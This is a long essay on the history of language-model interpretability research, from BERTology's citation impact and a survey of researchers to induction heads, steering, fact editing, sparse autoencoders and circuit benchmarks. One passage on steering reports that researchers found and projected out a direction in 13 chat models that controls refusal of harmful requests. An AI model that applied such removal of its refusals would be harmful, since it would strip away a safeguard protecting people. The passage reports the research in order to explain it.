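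They first compared how many citations papers from different tracks receive. Averages are misleading here, because a few famous papers collect most of the citations. They used the citation success index instead, which is the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another:

CSI(A, B) = number of pairs in which the paper from A has more citations / number of all pairs

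Suppose track A has three papers with 2, 10 and 40 citations, and track B has three with 1, 5 and 300. The table shows whether the paper from A has more citations in each of the nine possible pairs of one paper from each track.

| | B: 1 citation | B: 5 citations | B: 300 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 citations | Yes | No | No |
| A: 10 citations | Yes | Yes | No |
| A: 40 citations | Yes | Yes | No |

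Track A has more citations in five of the nine pairs, so its index against B is 56%. B has a higher average, 102 citations to A's 17, but only because of one paper.

An interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more often than a machine translation paper from the same year. The figure would be about 50% if the two tracks were equally cited, so the advantage is clear but modest. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability that year.

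Mosbach and colleagues found that most of the citations came from outside interpretability, which makes these scores stronger evidence of wider influence than if interpretability researchers had mainly cited one another. To estimate the track of each paper published outside ACL and EMNLP, they trained a classifier on titles and abstracts. They checked its labels on 556 papers by hand and found that every paper it had labelled as interpretability was correct, but that it had identified only 42% of the interpretability papers.

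Mosbach and colleagues say their estimates are conservative because the classifier missed so many interpretability papers. But the missed papers probably inflate the share of citations from outside the field, since citations from them are counted as outside citations.

A check that used only papers with official track labels is more convincing. Of the 2,283 citations to interpretability papers in this smaller network, 846 came from other interpretability papers and the other 63% came from outside the track. Interpretability ranked near the middle of all tracks by share of outside citations. Interpretability work made up 11.2% of the references in papers on large language models, compared with 1.3% in papers on sentiment analysis.

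Mosbach and colleagues also measured betweenness centrality, which depends on how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others. The typical interpretability paper scored higher on this measure than the typical paper in any other track except large language models. They interpret this as a sign that interpretability is central to the field. The high score may also arise because analysis papers cite widely. A study of whether BERT can parse sentences will cite papers on both parsing and language models, which places it between the two literatures even if it has no influence on either.

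### Influence on other people's methods

A citation can range from a passing mention to an acknowledgement that a paper builds directly on the cited work. Researchers mostly cite the best-known interpretability papers as background and the best-known papers from other tracks for their methods. To look for deeper influence, Mosbach and colleagues used the "highly influential" label that Semantic Scholar automatically assigns to some citations.

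They found 456 papers from outside interpretability with such a citation to at least one of the field's ten most-cited papers. More than a third of them proposed a new method, which is evidence against the claim that interpretability research never leads to better models.

However, of the 50 most-cited papers from outside interpretability, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability paper. Most of the 50 presented widely used models, methods or datasets. The true number may be lower than 28 because the classifier missed many interpretability papers. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that highly influential work acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them.

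Some of the influence on new methods is also less direct than it sounds. One of their examples is new methods for reducing bias, many of which cite CrowS-Pairs or StereoSet, the two collections of sentences about social groups. A researcher who scores a new method on such a collection is using a benchmark rather than a discovery about how BERT works. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had also found serious faults in both collections, so influential work is not necessarily sound.

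### What 138 researchers answered

Between March and June 2024, Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed people who work on language processing. They received 138 responses, 61% of them from people who did not work on interpretability. The table shows how many in each group reported each of three kinds of influence on their work.

| Influence | Work on interpretability | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
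| Changes their view of what models can and cannot do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Only nine people said interpretability research did not affect their work, and 133 considered it important. Most agreed that the field would have progressed more slowly without this research over the previous five years, roughly the period since BERT's release, but most did not think the progress would have been impossible.

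Opinions differed more by area. Among respondents, 72% called interpretability "very important" for work on bias, and 63% said the same for work on reasoning and factual knowledge. For engineering large language models, 31% said it was not important, the highest share for any of the survey's five areas.

The result of 133 out of 138 is weak evidence about the whole field. Mosbach and colleagues recruited people through their own networks, social media and mailing lists, and people who thought interpretability was a waste of time had little reason to complete a twelve-minute survey about it. The sample was also young, with PhD students making up 41% of it and only five full professors. Only one respondent was a practitioner who did not do research.

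Comparisons within the sample are more useful. Respondents who worked on interpretability, read a lot of it or often used its concepts gave it less credit for progress than other respondents did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may know the field better. Insiders may also judge it by the average paper, while outsiders mostly read the papers that stand out. Enthusiasm among the volunteers cannot easily explain the difference, since the people closest to the subject were more critical.

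The survey also contains some evidence of how long BERTology's methods remained influential. Respondents could name papers that had affected their own work, and they named 29 of them more than once. About a third of these 29 papers analysed representations, about a quarter involved probing and about a fifth analysed attention.

### How researchers remember the boom

In 2025, Quanta Magazine published an oral history of language research based on interviews with 19 current and former researchers. Most of it is about GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but the opening describes the arrival of the Transformer and BERT.

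Anna Rogers, who later led the survey that helped establish the name BERTology, remembers an "explosion" in which everybody was writing papers about BERT. Her research group decided it had to work on BERT too, "because that's what's trending". She was a young postdoc and accepted this as what the field was doing. Julian Michael, then a PhD student, recalls that many people abandoned their projects when BERT came out. Benchmark scores then rose much faster than expected, so researchers demanded more and harder benchmarks.

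Ellie Pavlick remembers a Google workshop in New York where Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the Transformer's designers, stressed that the design owed little to any insight about language. The main reaction, she says, was "This is all just hacks." Tom McCoy's research team considered looking into Transformers in the summer of 2017 but decided they were a passing fad. By 2019, Pavlick had coauthored the study that found the classical language pipeline in BERT, and McCoy had led the HANS study. Any sign of linguistic structure inside a Transformer surprised people who had seen the design as a collection of engineering tricks, and it needed explaining.

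Sam Bowman, who checked submissions to a benchmark's leaderboard, noticed that more and more of them came from scaling up old or simple ideas. He recalls that people generally assumed at the time that Transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. If researchers did assume this, it would help explain why so many of them thought BERT worth years of detailed study, because it would have seemed likely to stay near the best available.

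The interviewees spoke more than five years after the events, when ChatGPT had already changed many of their careers. Recollections of having seen early that scale would matter deserve more caution than admissions of having dismissed the Transformer. Quanta also chose the speakers and edited their answers, so its history is good evidence that some researchers felt pressure to study BERT, but not of how many did. Mosbach and colleagues cite another set of interviews, which Gururaja and colleagues conducted in 2023 to learn what researchers thought had shaped the field and its changes of direction.

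### Cheap experiments and fast publication

Rogers's group had practical reasons to follow the trend. BERT was free and took little compute to run, and anyone could compare a new probing result with dozens of others on the same checkpoint. Pretraining a new model to check an old finding took far more compute, and a paper that only confirmed the finding was hard to publish.

The organisers of BlackboxNLP, the field's own workshop, recognise this last problem. Their *Call for Papers* (2026) says that work testing known results on new models and datasets is "typically challenging to publish", although they consider it a great service to the community. Rogers and colleagues made a similar complaint about test data in 2020. They thought datasets without shortcuts were unlikely to appear while researchers valued new models more than new datasets. A researcher therefore had more to gain from trying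 a new probe on the old checkpoint than from checking someone else's probe on a new checkpoint.

Researchers also posted most new results online as preprints, before peer review. The first version of the BERTology survey cites Dodge and colleagues' study of 2,100 fine-tuning runs, which appeared the same month. Criticism could be just as quick. Less than a year after Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, rival information-theoretic accounts of probing, one by Voita and Titov and the other by Pimentel and colleagues, appeared within a month of each other.

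The drawback was that researchers could treat a result as established without any formal review. The final version of the survey still cites Goldberg's tests of subject-verb agreement as a preprint, more than a year and a half after he posted them. Those tests have held up fairly well, but readers had to judge them for themselves.

### Depending on companies for models

BERTology depended on Google's decision to give BERT away, and the 25 new models that made it possible to check the old findings also came from Google.

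This dependence on downloadable models became obvious in June 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3 but did not release its weights. Users could pay to send the model text and receive its output, but they could not read its vectors, train probes on them or switch off its attention heads. Researchers therefore could not apply most of BERTology's methods to it.

According to Quanta Magazine, researchers disagreed about whether to study GPT-3 at all. Bowman says that for a while many people frowned on publishing studies mainly about a private model that others had to pay to use. Michael remembers critics using the term "API science" for experiments on a commercial product that nobody could reproduce, while others replied that researchers had to study the frontier. Rogers considered building another benchmark but stopped seeing the point. She called finding out what GPT-3 could and could not do "product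 testing for free".

BERTology relied on free software from Hugging Face, a company with its own priorities. Nazneen Rajani, who worked there, recalls that her manager called her shortly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. He told her that the company had dismissed some of its research team and that the rest would work on either pretraining models or training them to follow instructions. Until then, she says, everyone had basically done their own research.

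McCoy says that ChatGPT ended entire types of academic language research, not just individual projects. Interpretability was less vulnerable, because building a better model does not explain how models work. The harder problem for BERTologists was that the model they knew best was no longer the one people most wanted to understand.

### The complaint that findings were not useful

Mosbach and colleagues asked respondents what interpretability research lacked. A quarter of those who answered said it lacked a unified understanding or attention to the big picture. The next most common complaints were that the work was not useful in practice, did not improve models and gave no guidance on what to do. One in ten said that researchers had not agreed on which methods to trust. Mosbach and colleagues recommend looking for general truths about architectures and behaviour instead of results about particular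 models, and for findings that lead to new ways of building or using language systems.

These complaints were about interpretability in general, but they apply especially to a field named after one model. BERTologists had also promised practical benefits. Rogers and colleagues introduced the first version of their survey by saying that not knowing why BERT works "limits further hypothesis-driven improvement of the architecture".

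The record on that promise is mixed. Compression is the best example of a practical benefit. Studies by Michel and colleagues and by Kovaleva and colleagues had shown that BERT could lose many of its heads, and even whole layers, with little harm. Rogers and colleagues describe pruning as a technique that uses this redundancy to reduce computation. Consistent with this, papers on efficient methods cite interpretability research more often than papers in most other areas do.

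Researchers tested one of the best-supported changes to BERT's training, dropping next-sentence prediction, by training models with and without that objective and comparing their scores. The change did not depend on probes or attention maps, so engineers could improve BERT by trial and error while analysts were still arguing about what it encoded.

Several survey respondents rejected the idea that interpretability research should be judged by its effect on other work. One wrote, "Without it, we're not doing science," and another, "It's cool! That's enough for me." A third blamed narrow definitions of utility on "extrinsic sociological factors in the broader field of AI". Mosbach and colleagues sympathise, and expect that the field may come to value other qualities more as language systems become part of everyday life.

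This is a good answer to the charge of uselessness, since a true account of how BERT processes language would be worth having even if nobody used it to build a better model. But it doesn't address the complaint about model-specific findings, because a fact about one checkpoint may satisfy an engineer who uses only that checkpoint, but not someone who wants to understand language models. Researchers who are serious about understanding especially need the repeat experiments that the field's incentives discouraged.

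### The institutions in 2026

BlackboxNLP has outlasted the boom that made it popular. The organisers of the most recent edition received 99 submissions and accepted 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts, according to its proceedings, ACL's *The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025). Only one of the full papers has BERT in its title, and it compares BERT with newer models. Thirteen mention large language models or LLMs in their titles.

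The 2025 workshop also tried to address the lack of agreement about methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its shared task, in which teams tested their methods on a common benchmark. One track was for methods that locate circuits, the connected parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. Such a comparison would have been useful in 2019, when the choice of method for extracting grammar from BERT could reverse the ranking of two models.

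Researchers still study BERTology's original questions. The topics for the 2026 workshop include the linguistic properties of contextual word vectors and whether researchers can decode interpretable information from a network's representations. Belinkov, who wrote the 2021 review of probing, is one of the organisers. The ACL conference (2026) also hosted a symposium called "Linguistics and NLP in the LLM Era". Its speakers included Allyson Ettinger and Tom McCoy, who had both built tests that exposed weaknesses in BERT.

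The most direct response to BERTology's problems is a new track at BlackboxNLP 2026 on reproducibility and reliability. The organisers invite short papers that repeat established interpretability results and test them more rigorously. They give two main reasons for the track. The first is that popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, a danger that Zhang and Bowman pointed out for probes in 2018. The second is that "interpretability illusions" in models such as BERT and GPT-2 suggest that some findings may hold only for particular datasets or models. Bolukbasi and colleagues used that phrase for neurons whose apparent meaning changed with the text.

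The organisers particularly want papers that use controls such as random baselines, report effect sizes and test whether a result holds for other datasets and models. BlackboxNLP (2026) asks participants in its Reproducibility Challenge to apply similar checks to recent papers, including testing other languages and removing one component at a time. The workshop will meet in Budapest in late October 2026.

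## What later interpretability took from BERTology, and what it rediscovered

Many methods that researchers now use on large language models resemble those of BERTology, but not all of them came from it. Some later researchers built on the earlier work and cited it, some took the idea from a common source, and others worked it out again without knowing that anyone had tried it. The origins vary partly because a second group began to study language models in 2021, under the name mechanistic interpretability, and at first had little contact with the people who had studied BERT.

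### Two communities

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in a series of posts about image-recognition networks that OpenAI researchers began in March 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most people who interpreted such networks at the time highlighted the pixels that most affected the output, a practice that was attracting growing criticism. Olah has confirmed that he chose the new name to distinguish his work from that practice. His group tried to work out what individual neurons did and how their connections formed circuits.

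This approach was new in computer vision. In 2021, members of the group who had moved to Anthropic turned to language models, whose vectors, attention heads and neurons other researchers had been studying for about five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the newcomers' goals and methods directly continued the field's existing work.

Researchers in NLP interpretability published at the ACL conferences and BlackboxNLP. Until mid-2023, those in mechanistic interpretability mostly used blogs, chat groups, invitation-only workshops and forums such as LessWrong. Many mechanistic interpretability researchers came from outside NLP, and often joined because they feared that AI might threaten human existence. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous research. Popular guides to the field often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers could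 easily miss the work on BERT.

This also makes the new field's size hard to measure. For *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched an academic database for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 publications from 2024. A search for "interpretable machine learning" found 960 from the same year. They point out that the database omits blogs and forums, and some researchers do relevant work without calling it mechanistic interpretability.

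When mechanistic interpretability researchers began to publish at academic conferences, others accused them of reinventing old methods. In 2023, Belinkov complained that one paper on controlling language models ignored about five years of earlier work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Activation patching is a well-documented case. Vig's and Geiger's groups had both used it on language models in 2020, but in his guide to the field, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, credited it to a 2022 paper.

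Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from NLP interpretability, and much of their evidence for the dispute comes from their colleagues' social media posts. But they asked Olah and Nanda for comments, and they credit the newer community with making interpretability popular. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who write as outsiders, think the clash led to a productive exchange. They cite Saphra and Wiegreffe as saying that both communities pursued AI safety, but Saphra and Wiegreffe describe worry about catastrophic risk as characteristic of the newcomers.

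### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". The table applies them to three studies of BERT: Goldberg's cloze tests of grammar, Jawahar and colleagues' probes of its layers, and Geiger and colleagues' swaps of vectors between sentences.

| Use | What counts as mechanistic | Cloze tests | Probes | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Explaining a network through causal mechanisms inside it | No | No | Yes |
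| Broad technical | Any study of a network's internals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by members of the new community | No | No | No |
| Broad cultural | All research on interpreting AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some BERTologists were doing mechanistic interpretability, in the narrow technical sense, in the year Olah introduced the name, but none were in the narrow cultural sense, whatever their methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe think many researchers in NLP interpretability later adopted the label because it attracted students and grants. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, had given millions of dollars to the field.

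### The case for reverse engineering

Mechanistic interpretability researchers aim to do more than find information inside a network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares their aim to turning a compiled computer program back into human-readable source code. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines the field as reverse engineering networks "from the learned weights down to human-interpretable algorithms". The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) says the field is distinguished mainly by its ambition to reverse engineer networks comprehensively and its focus on safety.

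Elhage and colleagues worried that developers and users were still discovering harmful behaviour in large models years after training. They hoped a full account of a model's computations would help people anticipate such problems. They believed nobody had yet attempted a project for Transformers comparable to Olah's work on vision. But they acknowledged that many of their points had already appeared in other papers, so the charge of reinvention is only partly fair.

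Their method shows what they thought was missing. A probe can show what a vector contains, and an attention map can show where a head puts its weight, but neither shows how these lead to a prediction. Elhage and colleagues studied tiny models that predict the next token and have attention layers but no fully connected networks. For a model with one layer, leaving out some technical details, they could write the scores for the next token as a sum:

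scores at position *i* = *W*_U *W*_E *t*ᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ *W*_U *W*ʰ_O *W*ʰ_V *W*_E *t*ⱼ

Here *t*ᵢ identifies the token at position *i*, and *W*_E converts it into a vector. The matrices *W*_V and *W*_O determine what head *h* passes on from a token, αʰᵢⱼ is the head's attention weight, and *W*_U converts a vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The first term of the sum represents what the model can predict from the current token alone, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each remaining term represents the effect of one earlier token through one head.

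The matrices do not change after training, so an analyst can multiply them to see which next tokens a head would favour for any token it attends to, without running the model on any text. Kobayashi and colleagues had measured the length of the vector that each attention weight multiplies. Elhage and colleagues' calculation goes further by showing which predictions that vector makes more likely.

But the models had at most two layers, while GPT-3 has 96. Elhage and colleagues said they had made much less progress on fully connected networks, and called this a major weakness. Their account was much fuller than the BERTologists' partial results, but it described models that, unlike BERT, nobody used.

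In a 2024 talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda says the field's core hypothesis is that models learn algorithms people can understand. He says the task is to understand them rigorously "without tricking ourselves". The same worry led Hewitt and Liang to devise control tasks for probes. Nanda has since said that the hope of fully understanding a model has not really worked out.

### From single heads to pairs of heads

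The induction head is the clearest case of a later group building on studies of attention heads and adding something important. Elhage and colleagues discovered it in their two-layer models, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for it in larger ones (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Ada" was followed by "Bell" earlier, the head makes "Bell" more likely the next time "Ada" appears.

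This takes two heads in different layers. Suppose that the text is "Ada Bell waved and Ada". A head in an early layer, called a previous-token head, adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector:

| Token | Vector after the early layer contains | Matches "comes after Ada"? |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | Ada | No |
| Bell | Bell, comes after Ada | Yes |
| waved | waved, comes after Bell | No |
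| and | and, comes after waved | No |
| Ada | Ada, comes after and | No |

At the second "Ada", the induction head computes a query that matches any key containing "comes after Ada". The only match is "Bell", so the head puts most of its attention weight there and copies "Bell" into the prediction. A one-layer model cannot do this, because its heads compute their keys before any head has added information about the preceding token.

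BERTologists, including Clark's and Kovaleva's groups, had already found heads that attend to neighbouring tokens. Olsson and colleagues cite earlier papers on attention heads and note that researchers widely accept that previous-token heads form in many models. They explain a purpose such heads can serve. Saphra and Wiegreffe see studying how heads interact as the advance over Kovaleva and colleagues' work on individual heads.

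Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by testing it on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must make that token more likely. Since the sequence is random, associations learned in training cannot explain a head's success. Clark and colleagues' test for grammatical heads checked only where a head attended.

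Olsson and colleagues also made the much larger claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They define in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measure it by subtracting the average error on the 50th token from that on the 500th. They studied 34 models during training and removed individual heads more than 50,000 times. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply at the same time. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point in training, the timing of the improvement shifted too.

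Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues describe their evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning as correlational and of medium strength. This is fair, because the heads and in-context learning develop together and may have a common cause.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some causal evidence from bigger models. Without any of their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little or no effect. This is good evidence that induction heads are needed for these sequences, but ordinary text contains many other clues that a model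 can use.

The simple algorithm also doesn't fully describe induction heads. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced the attention weights of previous-token heads and induction heads in two-layer models with weights from simple rules. The previous-token rule recovered 99% of the performance the model lost when he removed those heads. The induction rule recovered about 65%, and a rule that also covered longer patterns recovered another 10%.

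Researchers also disagree about whether the account of induction heads meets the field's own standard of explaining a computation from input to output. Nanda says it does. Saphra and Wiegreffe say a complete explanation would also need to cover how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it produces the answer after attending to the earlier occurrence.

Olsson and colleagues point out that research on attention heads often tacitly assumes that the same heads form in different models. They quote a warning from the vision project that if this were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on "a handful of models of particular societal importance". BERTologists had concentrated on one model, BERT, and had made most of their claims about individual heads before the tests on 25 retrained BERTs.

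### From probes to steering

Probes changed least in the move to larger models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability train linear classifiers on a model's vectors much as Liu and colleagues did. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the old criticisms still apply, especially the lack of evidence that the model uses what the probe finds. They also connect later probes that reflect a model's own processing to the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a vector from a lower layer to see what the model would predict at that point. Critics have said that the logit lens, too, gives a largely incomplete causal explanation.

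Nanda, who now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective. He was talking about safety, where a probe can be useful without explaining anything. For example, a probe that detects requests for help with a cyberattack has to work on new text, but the model need not use the same information to choose its answer.

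Steering goes beyond detection by changing a vector while the model is producing text:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

The direction **v** might be the average vector for cheerful texts minus the average for gloomy ones, and α sets the strength of the change. If the model then writes more cheerfully, the direction affects its behaviour, which a probe alone cannot show.

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering back to before BERTology, to word2vec, a 2013 method that gave each word a fixed vector. These vectors allowed arithmetic such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which gives a vector close to "queen". Pires and colleagues similarly shifted multilingual BERT's vectors for English sentences towards German, but they did not feed the altered vectors back into the model to see what it would predict.

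Removing a direction is closer to BERTology. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in each of 13 chat models that controlled whether the model refused harmful requests. They removed it with the same projection formula that amnesic probing uses. The formula is standard linear algebra, so using it doesn't show that they took it from work on BERT. But they face the same question as Elazar and colleagues about what else the projection removes besides the intended property.

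Researchers have also used newer methods to test BERTology's claims. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (Hatua, 2025) uses activation patching to test whether different layers of GPT-2 do different linguistic work, an idea taken from Tenney's and Jawahar's groups. Swapping a positive word for a negative one had the most effect in the first four layers. Hatua expected changes of context, such as negation and sarcasm, to have the most effect in the middle layers, but their effects peaked near the beginning or end of the network.

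This is weak evidence against the older account. Hatua measured the effects with a linear probe trained on the last layer, so replacing a vector in that layer changes the probe's input directly. A peak in that layer does not mean GPT-2 does anything special with context there.

### From factual blanks to edited facts

Petroni and colleagues' cloze tests had shown that BERT could complete many facts, but not where it stored them. In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that the fully connected networks act as memories. If **k**ₘ is the vector of weights leading into neuron *m* and **v**ₘ is the vector leading out of it, the network's output is, apart from constants,

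FF(**h**) = Σₘ *f*(**h** · **k**ₘ) **v**ₘ

where *f* is a simple function that mostly suppresses negative numbers. On this view the keys **k**ₘ are detectors and the values **v**ₘ are memories, the idea behind Dai and colleagues' later search for knowledge neurons in BERT. The formula describes any such network, so the substantial claim is that the keys and values mean something.

To test this, Geva and colleagues took the texts that most strongly activated some of the neurons in a 16-layer language model and asked people to look for patterns in them. The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron. The patterns were mostly superficial in the lower layers and more often about meaning in the upper ones, and the paper said Jawahar's and Liu's studies had found a similar order. But Geva and colleagues took their texts from a single collection, and Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that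 this method can mislead.

Kevin Meng and colleagues took Geva and colleagues' idea to a larger GPT-2 in 2022 with a method called ROME. They first located a fact by a procedure called causal tracing:

1. Run "The Space Needle is in downtown ___", which the model completes with "Seattle", and save all its vectors.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the starting vectors for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle".
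3. Repeat the noisy run with one saved vector restored, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Restoring vectors at the last token of the subject's name often had a large effect, particularly in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that the fully connected networks there retrieve facts about the subject. They cited Vig and colleagues' causal mediation analysis as a source for the tracing. They also drew their new set of test facts from a collection of paraphrased prompts that had started from the templates in Petroni and colleagues' LAMA test.

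They then edited the fact. If **k** is the key for the subject and **v**\* is the value that would produce the new answer, a simplified version of the edit is

*W*′ = *W* + (**v**\* − *W***k**)**k**ᵀ / (**k**ᵀ**k**)

Suppose that **k** = (1, 2), that *W***k** = (3, 1), and that the new answer needs (3, 6). The difference is (0, 5) and **k**ᵀ**k** = 5, so the edit adds (1, 2) to the second row of *W* and leaves the first row unchanged. The edited matrix turns **k** into (3, 6). A key at right angles to **k**, such as (2, −1), gives the same result as before, because its product with the added row is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. The full method also uses the average pattern of other keys to change their results less.

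In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found almost no relation between how well an edit worked in a layer and how large an effect causal tracing found there. Knowing which layer they had edited helped far more in predicting an edit's success than knowing the tracing result for that fact. The success of Meng and colleagues' edits had seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stored the facts, but if they had, edits should work best in the layer where tracing finds the largest effect.

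In Elhage and colleagues' description of a Transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. This may explain the finding, because a new answer added in one layer can outweigh an old answer from another. Hase and colleagues' result shows that a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the fact, which agrees with Niu and colleagues' later objection that similar edits can also change grammar. Causal tracing may still be right about which vectors carry the fact in a normal run.

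It is unclear which interpretability work counts as "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Nanda's guide classes activation patching as mechanistic, but not ROME, which uses activation patching to edit models.

### From neurons to sparse features

Research on neurons drew less on BERTology. In 2020, Olah's group reported that one neuron in a vision model could respond to several unrelated things. Bolukbasi and colleagues described something similar in BERT the following year. Elhage and others later studied an explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a network can represent three features with two numbers if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart and usually only one feature is present at a time.

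If superposition is common, examining one neuron at a time will rarely work. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate the features. In its basic form, it turns a vector **h** into a much longer list of numbers **f**, then reconstructs the vector from the list:

**f** = ReLU(*W*₁**h** + **b**₁)

**ĥ** = *W*₂**f** + **b**₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

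‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σₘ |*f*ₘ|

so the list must allow an accurate reconstruction while keeping most of its entries at or near zero. Researchers call the entries latents and hope that each one stands for a single concept. Sparse autoencoders became popular after Anthropic published promising results in 2023, though Saphra and Wiegreffe note that researchers in language processing had been interested in sparse representations since at least 2018.

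In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested whether the latents of a sparse autoencoder encode part of speech, returning to one of BERTology's oldest questions. They took vectors from layer 30 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and used an existing autoencoder to turn each vector of 4,096 numbers into 131,072 latents. They then trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word in a corpus of about 250,000 tokens.

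They wanted to know whether each part of speech had its own latent. For each class, they ranked the latents by their weight in the probe and counted how many it took for at least one to be active on 95% of the words in it. If one latent were active on 60% of determiners and another on a further 36%, two would be enough. Small classes such as determiners needed few latents, while large ones such as nouns and verbs generally needed more. The selected groups contained 498 latents in total, 12% of which belonged to more than one group.

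No latent was exclusive to one part of speech. Bondielli and colleagues report a score implying that a typical word activated between three and four of the 17 groups of latents, including the right one. Some latents also responded to the first word of a sentence, whatever its part of speech.

The comparison with other inputs makes the result less impressive. Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over all parts of speech, with each counting equally.

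| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse latents | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Original vectors, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Original vectors before any context | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Sparse latents, with a random tag for each word | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The last row is a control task of the kind Hewitt and Liang proposed, and Bondielli and colleagues cite them. The 34-point gap in accuracy suggests that the probe did more than memorise words. But vectors without context did as well as the latents, so the latents may mostly reflect each word's usual part of speech. That weakens Bondielli and colleagues' conclusion that word identity plays only a minor role. They also accept that small classes may need few latents simply because they contain few words.

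Bondielli and colleagues claim only that the autoencoder shows how the information is divided up, not that it makes a better probe. They studied one model and one autoencoder, and they did not switch off any latents to see whether the model used them. They cite two other studies from 2025 that raise broader doubts. In one, probes on sparse latents did not consistently beat simple baselines across 113 classification tasks. In the other, better scores on the usual measures of autoencoder quality often did not lead to better results on practical tasks.

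### A common test for circuits

NLP interpretability researchers and mechanistic interpretability researchers have worked more closely since 2023. BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability that year, and Belinkov publicly invited people in that field to submit papers to NLP conferences. Nanda conceded that mechanistic interpretability researchers had not engaged enough with those conferences. ACL's rules on preprints had also discouraged them, until ACL relaxed the rules in 2024.

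Four teams submitted ten methods to the workshop's 2025 shared task, which used a benchmark whose creators include Geiger, Wiegreffe and Belinkov. Hinrich Schütze, who had tested BERT on negation in 2019, was on one of the teams looking for circuits in newer models.

One of the tasks for finding circuits used sentences like "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom handed a book to ___", where the answer is "Ann". To test a circuit, the organisers kept its parts as they were and replaced everything outside it with values from a run on a different sentence, one that favoured a different answer. Arad and colleagues define the circuit's faithfulness as

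faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing))

where *m* is how strongly the network prefers the right answer to the one from the other sentence. If *m* is 4 for the full model, −4 when everything has been replaced and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75.

The organisers averaged this over circuits of different sizes in two ways. The distance score measures how far faithfulness is from 1, so a low score means the circuits behave like the full model. The performance score is higher the more strongly the circuits favour the right answer. The table shows results on sentences of this type for GPT-2 and the newer Qwen-2.5.

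| Method | Distance, GPT-2 | Distance, Qwen | Performance, GPT-2 | Performance, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Discard connections with unstable effects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Combine several methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Trace whole paths through the network | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Two methods did well on both models, but the third worked on GPT-2 and did only somewhat better than chance on Qwen. Many entries in the full results are missing, so it is hard to judge how well any method works in general. A performance score above 1 means the reduced network favored the right answer more strongly than the full one did, much as BERT sometimes improved when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled some of its heads. Such a circuit is a poor description of what the full model does, even though it performs well. Arad and colleagues found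 no clear winner, because the best method depended on the measure.

In the other track, methods had to find the part of a vector that holds a particular piece of information, such as a city's country. The organisers tested them by copying that part from one run into another and counting how often the answer changed as expected. They credit this type of swap to Vig's and Geiger's groups. For countries in Llama 3.1, the best earlier method succeeded 58% of the time, and two new methods from one team reached 70%.

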